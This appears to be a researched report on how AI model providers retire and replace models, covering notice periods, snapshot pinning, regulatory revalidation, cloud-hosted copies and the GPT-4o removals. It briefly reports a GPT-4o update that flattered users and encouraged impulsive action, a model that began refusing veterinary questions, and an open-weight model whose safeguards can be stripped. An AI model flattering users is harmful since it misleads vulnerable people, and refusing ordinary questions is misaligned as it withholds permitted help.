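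Verint had an easier time, although its system handles 5.3 million chats a month. Its engineers tested eleven models that had passed its checks on privacy, cost and licensing. They fixed one model's XML errors by adding a few examples to the prompt. Otherwise the old prompt carried over "surprisingly well", and neither manual rewriting nor automatic tools produced a clearly better one. Verint chose two models to replace Claude 3 Haiku because its preferred one could not process files. Casey and colleagues expected the replacements to answer at least as well as before, faster and at lower cost.

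So a forced move can leave an application better off, but Verint knew what a correct answer looked like and had the staff to check. Kim found that only 4.5% of the code changes mentioned a set of tests for comparing behavior, so many smaller teams may be switching models without measuring the result.

### Fine-tuned models disappear with their base

The extra training in a fine-tuned model works only with the weights it started from. Because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned copies together with their base model, a company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose its version on January 14, 2027, even if it still works well.

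A customer whose fine-tuned model was retired could once repeat the training on a newer model, but OpenAI is phasing out that option. On May 7, 2026, it barred organizations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On July 2, it also barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the option by January 6, 2027. After that, a customer that loses its fine-tuned model must try to put into a prompt what it used to teach the model with training examples, or take those examples to another provider.

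Users of a model with open weights have another option. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) describes subtracting a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, then adding the difference to another version of the base model. This method transferred skills from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.0, two of Meta's open-weight models. OpenAI's customers cannot use it because they never receive the weights.

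### When the interface changes too

A new model can also reject requests that the old one accepted. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and developers often set it low to get similar answers to the same question. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k, from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026. In that version, a request that includes any of them returns an error. Customers can stay on an earlier API version, but Claude 4.7 and later models reject unusual values there too.

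Anthropic plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2027 and recommends Opus 5.5 as its replacement. A customer who has set a low temperature must delete that setting to switch. Anthropic suggests using the prompt to guide the model instead, but asking for consistent answers in a prompt gives less control than setting the temperature. The GPT models that Xu and Wu tested do not accept a temperature setting either, so changing providers may not help.

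In other cases, customers must change more than the model's name to use the recommended replacement. To replace GPT-5 pro, they must request a special mode of GPT-6.1 Sol through a particular part of OpenAI's API. OpenAI also set November 30, 2026 as the end date for a feature that stored customers' prompts and for Evals, its service for testing models. Customers who relied on Evals had to move their tests to another tool less than two weeks before GPT-5 was due to shut down.

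### What a pinned snapshot protects against

Pinning means naming a fixed snapshot in each request instead of an alias, so the provider can't replace the weights behind the name a customer's software uses. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has used the name for several versions of its model, as Abraham and Bucknall note in *Silent Updates* (2026). Such a change can have large effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same alias.

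Programmers' guides therefore recommend pinning. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in AI software, lists writing "gpt-4o" instead of "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" as one of them. But customers cannot always tell which names are fixed. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that all nine offer names with a date or version. Only five document a name that customers can pin, and only two publish a central list of the snapshots that their aliases currently point to.

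Pinning a model snapshot fixes the weights, but the rest of the system can still change. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed three bugs that had made Claude Sonnet 4 worse without any change to the API, and pinning would not have protected customers from them. Chishti and colleagues recount that routing errors affected 16% of requests at their worst and that another bug inserted stray characters into answers.

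Researchers have also seen models change without explanation while their names stayed the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model that began refusing two veterinary questions between June and August. Over the same period, one of the biases under study halved, while a related one did not change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect in the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o that appeared in eight runs in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update by OpenAI. That is possible, but an exact zero in every run could also mean that something in the experiment had broken, even though the researchers checked their procedure and the model name.

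Such changes do not seem to be constant. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 API services over more than four months. The researchers compared the probabilities that each service assigned to a single next token, which can reveal even small changes. They detected 37 changes, so most services showed none. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, even though anyone can keep the published weights fixed. A company that serves such a model can still change how it runs the model.

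Pinning does not keep a model in service either. In 6 of the 118 migrations that Kim's reviewers examined, a pinned name was the immediate cause of the failure, because the software kept requesting a retired snapshot. Using a name without a date would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI listed "gpt-5" and its dated snapshot for shutdown on the same day, and Anthropic retired "claude-sonnet-4-5" along with the dated version.

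A customer who pins a snapshot can at least choose when to test the next one, up to the retirement date. Waiting may not make the eventual move much harder. In Xu and Wu's tests, going straight from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol reliably changed the results on 15% to 24% of the questions in each test, about the same as either of the smaller steps, because some of the changes canceled out. But that is only one short series of models, and Yu and colleagues found much larger changes between generations than between neighboring versions. With their simpler prompt, the negative flip rate from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash was only 2.3%.

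Pinning a snapshot becomes a problem if the snapshot turns out to be flawed. The developer can move everyone who uses an alias to a corrected model at once, but customers who pinned the flawed snapshot will keep using it until they change the model name in their software or the developer withdraws it.

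## What must be tested again when the model is part of a regulated process?

In a regulated process, an organization usually has to show that a tool works before relying on it. That evidence applies to the tool running a particular model. When that model is retired, the organization must work out how much of the evidence still holds for the replacement, and it may have to go back to a regulator. Revalidation means repeating the tests and approvals, and it may be necessary even if the new model scores higher on average.

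### When a US medical device needs a new submission

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. High-risk devices go through a stricter process called premarket approval, and their makers need FDA's agreement for a wider range of changes. The maker judges whether a change needs a submission to FDA and records smaller changes in its own quality files.

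Most makers of AI medical devices would build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI or Google, rather than train a large language model themselves. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA expects the device maker to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model alone. The model company's test results for a new model therefore cannot replace tests of the device with its particular prompts and filters.

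How much of the original evidence a new model puts in doubt depends on what the model does. In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their medication. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company describes it as the first cleared device with patient-facing language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* explains that the language model handles the conversation, while separate software calculates insulin instructions from rules set by clinicians. A replacement model might misunderstand a patient's blood sugar reading, but it would not choose the dosing rule. If the model recommended doses itself, replacing it would undermine much more of the evidence.

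### Agreeing on changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get permission for certain changes before making them. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan lists the changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks, both separately and together. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorizes both, the maker can later make those changes without a new submission. FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025.

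The maker has to set the pass marks in advance. It should compare the changed device with both the version FDA first reviewed and the latest one, which helps catch small declines that add up. If the changed device fails for a reason the maker cannot resolve, the maker should not release it.

FDA can seize a device, or ask a court to stop its sale, if the maker departs from the plan. Changing the plan generally takes another submission. If a provider retires a model at short notice and the only available replacement narrowly fails the agreed tests, the maker cannot lower the pass mark to keep its product running.

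Most makers of AI devices do not use these plans, according to a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues described in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Some have less need for one because they trained their own models, which no other company can retire.

### Can a plan cover another company's model?

FDA has not settled whether a maker can use such a plan to switch to another company's general-purpose model. Its guidance mostly assumes that makers retrain their own models. FDA wants the plan to list a limited number of specific changes and to detail the training data and retraining methods. A maker that rents its model can't supply most of those details, and the next model may not exist when the maker writes the plan. FDA's own advisory committee has also noted that makers using third-party models may struggle to provide evidence such as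 error rates and the repeatability of answers.

A device maker can choose the tests before knowing which model will be the replacement. It could commit to running every replacement through the same patient conversations, with the same graders and pass marks. It is unclear whether FDA would accept "any model that passes" as a specific change. The case for accepting it seems stronger with a device like UpDoc, where the model has a narrow job, than with one that gives open-ended medical advice.

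On August 18, 2026, FDA asked for comments on this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change policy. The options range from letting makers document a change in their own quality systems to requiring authorization before the change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA named change control plans as a possible mechanism and asked how makers should detect and evaluate changes to models they use from other companies.

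Comments closed on October 19, and Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA may decide on individual devices sooner. It authorized its first change control plans for AI devices as early as 2020, years before it published guidance on them. UpDoc's submission also had a change control plan, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. If that plan covers a new language model, other makers can cite it as a precedent.

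FDA is also considering a voluntary file in which model developers would give it confidential information that device makers could refer to. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the contents FDA has in mind, including known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. The file could save device makers some paperwork, but they would still have to test the finished device. FDA itself raised the concern that developers may see little reason to take part.

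None of this helps if the maker does not know that its model has changed. Automatic redirection of the kind Google now uses could cause a medical device to use an untested model on patients. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, suggested in 2024 that makers run the same test every night to catch unannounced changes.

### What US banks have to validate

For 15 years, the main US guidance on the models banks use was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out the new guidance, which the regulators expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

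Under SR 26-2, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. The bank checks whether the design makes sense and whether the model's outputs match what later happens, then monitors the model while it is in use. It does the same for a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret. How often the bank repeats this work depends partly on how much the model changes and how important it is to the business.

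If a business need is urgent, a bank can start using a model before validation is finished, provided it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. Replacing a model before its provider retires it could plausibly count as an urgent need. The FDA, by contrast, expects a device maker to get authorization before making a significant change that its plan does not cover.

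However, a footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore has detailed guidance for replacing a conventional credit model, but if it replaces the language model that summarizes its loan files, it has only a general instruction to use its own risk management to choose suitable controls.

Even where SR 26-2 applies, it is not binding. The regulators say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of generative AI. That request was still planned in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

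The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that existing expectations for managing risk still apply to these models. A cautious bank will probably act on that view. But how much a bank must retest when it changes a language model now depends more on its own policies than on any regulator's checklist.

### Substantial modification in the EU

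The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider must assess whether its system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

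A new model could count as a substantial modification if, for example, it made a hiring tool less accurate. As with FDA's change control plans, planning ahead helps. A provider that described future model replacements and the tests for them in its original assessment would have a good argument that a replacement is not a substantial modification. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so repeating it takes work but does not involve waiting for an official decision, as a US device maker might have to.

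Under the original Act, most of these rules were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing the model could therefore bring an older system under the rules.

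### How the work fits into a notice period

Suppose a company sells a device similar to UpDoc, and the developer of the device's language model announces a retirement date. The company concludes that it needs a new 510(k). FDA received UpDoc's submission on September 29, 2025 and cleared it on December 23, so the table uses 85 days for the review. All the other durations are fairly optimistic assumptions.

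| Step | Duration | Finished if a new 510(k) is needed | Finished if a plan covers the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a replacement and adapt the prompts | 20 days (assumed) | Day 20 | Day 20 |
| Test the device and have clinicians check its answers | 40 days (assumed) | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Write the submission | 20 days (assumed) | Day 80 | Not needed |
| FDA review | 85 days (UpDoc's first clearance) | Day 165 | Not needed |
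| Release the update and inform users | 15 days (assumed) | Day 180 | Day 75 |

With 60 days' notice, the old model disappears on the day the company finishes testing. The product is then unavailable for 120 days if the company needs a new 510(k), or 15 days if it has a plan that covers the change. Six months' notice (about 183 days) is just enough time for testing and a new 510(k), and if the company has such a plan, it leaves more than three months to spare.

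The assumed durations could easily be wrong, but a review as long as UpDoc's would by itself exceed a 60-day notice period. OpenAI gave API customers of GPT-4o 92 days, which would leave one week for the other work.

UpDoc's 85 days may be a poor guide to how long a repeat review would take, however. A repeat review could be quicker, because UpDoc's device was new, and FDA says it will concentrate on the most significantly modified parts of a changed device. FDA also has a lighter submission, the special 510(k), for some changes that makers can evaluate with well-established methods. But the 85 days leave out all the work UpDoc did before submitting, and a later applicant might wait longer.

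A company could start revalidating before it receives a notice. But recent Claude models have lasted 12 to 15 months, so if it began on the day a new model came out and took 180 days, it could use the approved version for only about six to nine months. By then it would need to have the next replacement almost ready, so revalidation could become nearly continuous for a small company.

Few cost figures for this work are public. Innolitics says that producing the evidence required before a device goes on sale can bankrupt a company, but it gives no amounts and sells help with such submissions. The cost of a model change probably varies widely, because rerunning a saved set of test conversations is much cheaper than organizing a new study with patients. FDA's discussion paper allows for either approach.

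### Does a new model start again in Utah?

Utah is testing a different approach, in which physicians oversee an AI system less closely as it treats more patients. In October 2026, the state began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a Becker's Hospital Review article, describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

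These thresholds are based on the number of patients, not the version of the model. Unless the state's agreement with Nolla says otherwise, the company could replace its model after the 500th patient and stay at the lightest level of oversight, even though physicians would have reviewed none of the new model's decisions.

If physicians check 100 independent cases and find no errors, the model's true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without an error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. Replacing the model loses this evidence, because the new model has no such record and the old model's results are weak evidence of how the new one will perform on cases where the two differ.

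Sending the new model back to the beginning would be the safest rule, and it would require only that a physician approve prescriptions for another 100 patients. But it would give Nolla a reason to put off replacing a model with a known problem. The state could instead run the new model on past cases before it treats anyone, then restart the count at a stage that depends on how often its decisions differ from the old model's. The risk in this pilot is also limited because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

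### Keeping a flawed model is a regulatory risk too

Once a company learns that its old model is flawed, keeping it is no longer the safe choice, even though the model already has its paperwork and a replacement would need all this testing. An earlier approval does not excuse a company that knows its model is giving harmful answers. FDA expects makers to keep monitoring a device's safety and performance after release, and its quality rules require corrective action when problems appear. The bank regulators say a model that no longer performs as expected may need adjustment or redevelopment, and they can act if a bank manages its models so poorly that its practices become unsafe.

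FDA could make replacement faster by accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, an option it is considering and asked about in its discussion paper. Innolitics strongly supports the idea, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version on one group of patients and will miss failures that appear in everyday use. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful, noting that FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

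Accepting less thorough testing makes more sense when replacing a flawed model than when launching a new product. Patients are already exposed to a known problem, so the risk of the replacement has to be compared with the harm the old model is doing.

A company can also switch the AI feature off while it tests a replacement. UpDoc's customers, for instance, could go back to having nurses call patients about their insulin. Doing this for the 120 days in the example above would take a lot of nurses' time, and a clinic that had cut those jobs after adopting the software might not be able to do it.

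## What happens to copies served by clouds, licensees and private owners?

When a developer retires a model, it switches off only the copies it controls. Cloud companies may keep running the same model for months, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can use them for as long as they like. A single model can therefore have several end dates, and a developer that discovers a flaw may be able to shut down only some of the copies.

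### Who can switch off each copy

A route is a channel through which users reach a model. The developer fully controls its own app and API, so it can stop offering a model there whenever it chooses.

The retirement date of a Claude model sold through another company's cloud depends on who operates the service. Anthropic operates some of these services, and its retirement dates apply there. AWS operates Amazon Bedrock and sets its own dates for it. Google Cloud offers both arrangements, under product names that differ only in the words "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed". Anthropic's dates apply to the first product and Google's to the second, so customers need to know which one they bought to look up the right date.

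Other companies build a model into their own products. Kore.ai sells software for building chat assistants, and some of its customers had connected it to GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud. When Microsoft announced an end date for two GPT-4o snapshots, Kore.ai sent a notice titled *Action Required* telling those customers to change the model in their own Microsoft accounts. The warning had to go from Microsoft to Kore.ai and then to the business using the assistant, and either recipient could have missed it.

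Some customers can also keep using a model after it is officially retired, through OpenAI's dedicated capacity or, on Bedrock, a private arrangement with the developer. Outsiders don't know how many of these deals exist. The developer is a party to them and can insist on a right to end them early, but it has no such control over weights that people have downloaded.

### Bedrock's notice periods

Under new AWS rules, models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026 come with a notice period of either six months or 45 days. Most get six months. Each model's information page lists its period, which is worth checking before building on the model because 45 days is shorter than the 60 days Anthropic gives its own customers.

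For older models, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least 12 months on Bedrock, including at least six months' notice. The developer can raise the price after the first three months of the notice period. Under both sets of rules, AWS closes the model to new customers when the notice period begins, and existing customers may lose access if they go 15 days without using it. A business that runs a model once a month to process invoices could lose access this way. AWS does not move customers to a replacement, so requests fail after the end date.

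AWS has not always given six months' notice. In October 2026, it announced end dates for five old Claude models in parts of Asia, Europe, Canada and Brazil, with 31 to 43 days' notice. Some customers there could have expected this, because AWS had ended Claude 3 Haiku in its main regions in September after the full six months. But by AWS's own dates, the notice period in the remaining regions began in October.

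### Why Claude lasts longer on Bedrock

AWS makes its own promises to Bedrock customers, so Anthropic's retirement dates do not bind it. The table compares the date Anthropic retired each model with the latest end date AWS had announced for any region.

| Model | Anthropic's API | Bedrock, latest announced date | Extra time on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | Jul 21, 2025 | Nov 27, 2026 | 494 days |
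| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Oct 28, 2025 | Nov 13, 2026 | 381 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Feb 19, 2026 | Nov 13, 2026 | 267 days |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Apr 20, 2026 | Nov 27, 2026 | 221 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jun 15, 2026 | Oct 14, 2026 | 121 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2026 | Jan 8, 2027 | 156 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nov 30, 2026 | Apr 8, 2027 | 129 days |

The longest gaps come from a few regions where AWS kept old models available long after retiring them elsewhere. For recent models, the gap is four to five months, mostly because AWS gives six months' notice and Anthropic gives two.

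A customer of Anthropic's API who needs more time could keep the same model by moving to AWS's Bedrock, but would have to move quickly. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AWS closed the model to new customers on October 8.

Two companies can also publish different dates for the same service. Anthropic's dates are supposed to apply to Claude on Microsoft Foundry, the Azure cloud service that sells AI models. In June 2026, Microsoft listed October 19 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4.1 there, but Anthropic retired the model on August 5. A customer who had read only Microsoft's schedule would have expected to keep the model about eleven weeks longer.

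### Microsoft moves some customers and cuts others off

Foundry customers learn a model's retirement date 18 months ahead (12 months for some developers' models), but Microsoft names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best available. Customers who reserve computing capacity can test the replacement in their own region for only about the last 30 days. Customers therefore have much less than 18 months to prepare for the replacement, which is especially difficult for regulated companies that need about six months to test and approve a new model.

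On Foundry, a deployment is a customer's own setup of a model, and what happens on the retirement date depends on its type. Standard deployments process requests in one region, Data Zone Standard deployments keep them within a larger area, and Global Standard deployments can send them anywhere. Provisioned deployments use reserved capacity.

| Deployment | What happens when the model retires |
|---|---|
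| Any of the three Standard types, upgrades allowed | Microsoft moves it to the replacement |
| Any of the three Standard types, upgrades refused | Requests fail |
| Provisioned | Requests fail unless the customer has already moved it |
| Preview model | Microsoft moves it to a newer version, or requests fail if there is none |

A customer who ignored every warning will quickly notice a failed deployment, because their product stops working. Provisioned deployments fail this way by default, though many customers presumably reserved the capacity because the product was important. Moving a provisioned deployment takes only 20 to 30 minutes and causes no downtime, but someone has to start the move.

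An automatic upgrade is easier to miss, and it can happen before the retirement date. *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API* (Mamidgi, 2026), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, quotes the original notice for GPT-4o, which scheduled automatic upgrades for the weeks before retirement. A customer who planned to finish testing on the last day could have found the new model already in use.

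Some customers could not test the replacement under the same conditions before the upgrade. When Microsoft upgraded Standard deployments of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in eight regions, it had not previously offered GPT-5.1 as a Standard deployment anywhere. Customers could try GPT-5.1 earlier on Global Standard, but a company that must keep its data in one region might not have been allowed to test it there with real cases.

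For high-risk and regulated products, Microsoft recommends manual upgrades with explicit approval of each new model. It suggests upgrading less critical products automatically, either when the old model expires or as soon as a new default appears. This seems right, but it means the products with the most demanding tests will stop working if their owners don't finish testing and approve a replacement before the old model expires. For a medical device, an outage is usually better than letting an untested model advise patients.

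Automatic upgrades are less dependable on Microsoft's separate cloud for US government agencies, where Microsoft does not upgrade a model if its replacement is unavailable in the same region and deployment type.

### When GPT-4o ended on each route

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT after almost two years of use, so there were many copies to retire. The table lists the end dates in order.

| Route | End date |
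|---|---|
| ChatGPT, most subscribers | Feb 13, 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, chatgpt-4o-latest | Feb 17, 2026 |
| Microsoft, Standard deployments of the May and August 2024 snapshots | Mar 31, 2026 |
| ChatGPT, custom GPTs for business and education customers | Apr 3, 2026 |
| Microsoft, other deployments of those snapshots | Oct 1, 2026 |
| Microsoft, November 2024 snapshot | Oct 1, 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, May 2024 snapshot | Oct 23, 2026 |
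| OpenAI's API, August and November 2024 snapshots, including fine-tuned copies | Jan 14, 2027 |
| Microsoft, fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 snapshot | Oct 1, 2027 |

Microsoft changed several of its dates. In January 2026, its notice gave March 31 as the end date for the two older snapshots across all deployment types. By February, that date applied only to Standard deployments and the other types had until October 1, according to a reply to Patel (2026) in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*. Microsoft's June schedule gave October 1 for all three snapshots and did not mention the earlier date. Dates also varied by region. A reply on Microsoft's support forum told a customer in eastern Australia to plan for June 3. Microsoft tells customers that it cannot extend a retirement date for them individually, although it can evidently postpone one for all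 customers.

The whole process takes almost 20 months. The cloud copy did not always last longest. Customers with a Standard deployment of the August 2024 snapshot lost it more than nine months before OpenAI's own API customers will.

Fine-tuned copies last longest because Microsoft saw a business opportunity in them. It first promised to run them until March 31, 2027, then added six months. While OpenAI was winding GPT-4o down, Microsoft, its largest partner, advertised that from April 2026 it would be "the only provider of fine tuning gpt-4o" and invited customers to bring their training data from elsewhere.

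For people who wanted the GPT-4o they knew from ChatGPT, the closest match in the API was chatgpt-4o-latest, the name OpenAI used for the version running in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed it four days after retiring the ChatGPT version, and the GPT-4o snapshots that remained in the API were older.

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, it explained that ChatGPT's voice mode and image generator used a similar base model and would not change. Leaving them alone was reasonable in a routine retirement. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o because of a flaw that came from the base model, it would have had to check those products as well.

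End dates for other models vary just as much. Microsoft's June schedule gave July 15, 2026 as the end date for o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI set October 23 for its own API, and Core42's *Model Deprecations and Retirements* gives November 19 for customers of Core42, a cloud company in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft recommends that US government customers replace GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI is also retiring. Microsoft plans to offer them GPT-4.1 until October 14, 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts it down in its own API.

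### Weights that anyone can download

Cloud companies also retire the open-weight models they host. On September 30, 2026, AWS gave six months' notice that it would retire more than two dozen, including versions of Meta's Llama and China's DeepSeek. This ends only AWS's service, so a customer can still download the same weights and run them on rented computers, which takes more work but keeps the exact model.

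That protection appeals to people who are about to lose a closed model. Someone on OpenAI's developer forum asked the company to release the weights of its video model Sora 2 before shutting it down. If OpenAI had agreed, it could never have withdrawn the model, whatever anyone later discovered about it.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared the trend to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Lawmakers had warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairs' warning that removing Chinese models would also take several years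 and cost taxpayers billions.

The chairs' foreword is more careful about how long removal takes. It says that removing deeply embedded technology, as Huawei's was, "takes years", but that replacing AI models "can take months of work" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Months seems believable for a company that knows where it uses a model, because careful migration requires a lot of testing and rewriting. The chairs also argue that AI models are much harder to trace than equipment, because people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. If removal did take years, much of that time would probably be spent finding the copies.

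A developer may know little about who uses its weights. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an Airbnb assistant running on a customized version of Alibaba's Qwen handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. If Alibaba found a serious flaw in that version of Qwen, it would have no customer account to close and no billing address to send a warning to. Airbnb would probably hear about the flaw anyway, but a small company using a renamed copy inside someone else's product might not. The investigation looked closely at only three companies, and the investigators, who were arguing for American alternatives, worried mainly about Chinese influence rather than faulty models.

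The chairs' twelve recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. It would be just as useful for withdrawing an American model, because a business warned about a particular snapshot could check the list instead of asking every supplier.

A list would not help with people who want to keep using a dangerous model. The chairs report that in September 2026, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. They say its ability matches that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Zhipu could take down the download page or publish a safer version, but neither would affect the copies that attackers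 already have.

### Would a safety withdrawal reach every copy?

A developer can immediately withdraw a model from its own app and API for safety reasons, but it promises much less in its public documents about withdrawing the model from other companies' clouds.

The clearest public commitment covers one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which AWS offers on Bedrock under OpenAI's own retirement terms, including the safety and compliance exception. If OpenAI used that exception, Bedrock customers could not rely on a longer AWS notice period. AWS publishes no similar exception for Claude. AWS's rules for older models let the developer start the notice period and later raise the price, but they still promise customers six months' notice.

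AWS would probably not keep selling a model for six months after Anthropic had called it dangerous. Contracts between developers and cloud companies may well give developers a faster way to stop a model. But most of these contracts are confidential, so customers do not know how suddenly they could lose Claude on Bedrock, and outsiders cannot check whether the developer could get the model removed.

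Microsoft does not specify how much notice it would give in an emergency retirement, or whether a request from the developer would be enough to trigger one. Its upgrade system would be quite well suited to the job. It could move most Standard customers to another model, and the remaining deployments would fail, so both groups would stop using the flawed model. The disruption would mainly affect provisioned customers and those who had refused upgrades, including the regulated companies that Microsoft advises to upgrade manually.

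Microsoft retires fine-tuned copies on a different schedule from their base models, so the copies can keep running after the base model has retired. They may also have the base model's flaw, since fine-tuning starts from the same weights. For GPT-4o, Microsoft would have to retire the fine-tuned copies early or accept that some customers will keep using them until October 2027.

A developer can only ask people who have downloaded a model's weights to stop using them, because it cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. A license could require users to stop running a faulty version, and large companies would probably comply because they have lawyers and something to lose. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licenses already require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such agreements would tell the developer whom to contact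 at those companies, but would not identify smaller users.

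## What happened when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, restored it and removed it again?

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 it gave subscribers no notice, and about a day later it promised to bring the model back. In February 2026 it gave most of them 15 days' notice and went ahead despite another protest.

### Fifteen months as the default

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 and presented it as good company. In the launch demonstration, the model laughed at jokes and presenters could interrupt it mid-sentence. That day CEO Sam Altman posted one word, "her", the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) recounts the launch in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), its history of the campaign to save GPT-4o.

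GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* reports that no other default has lasted as long, excluding the original ChatGPT model. Free users had it too, so most people who talked to GPT-4o had never picked it from a menu.

OpenAI knew before it first removed GPT-4o that the model had problems. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that led the model to flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began restoring an earlier version three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In a post published the week before GPT-5 came out, the company also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

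### August 2025: removal without notice

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired eight older models from ChatGPT. According to the release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and any conversation started with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

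Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that OpenAI wanted to simplify the app by offering fewer choices to its 700 million weekly users, the vast majority of whom only used the default (*ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* adds that Turley did not present the removal as a way to cut costs. The change also addressed a real problem, since many people had stayed on GPT-4o only because it was the default and had missed a year of improvements, as Willison points out.

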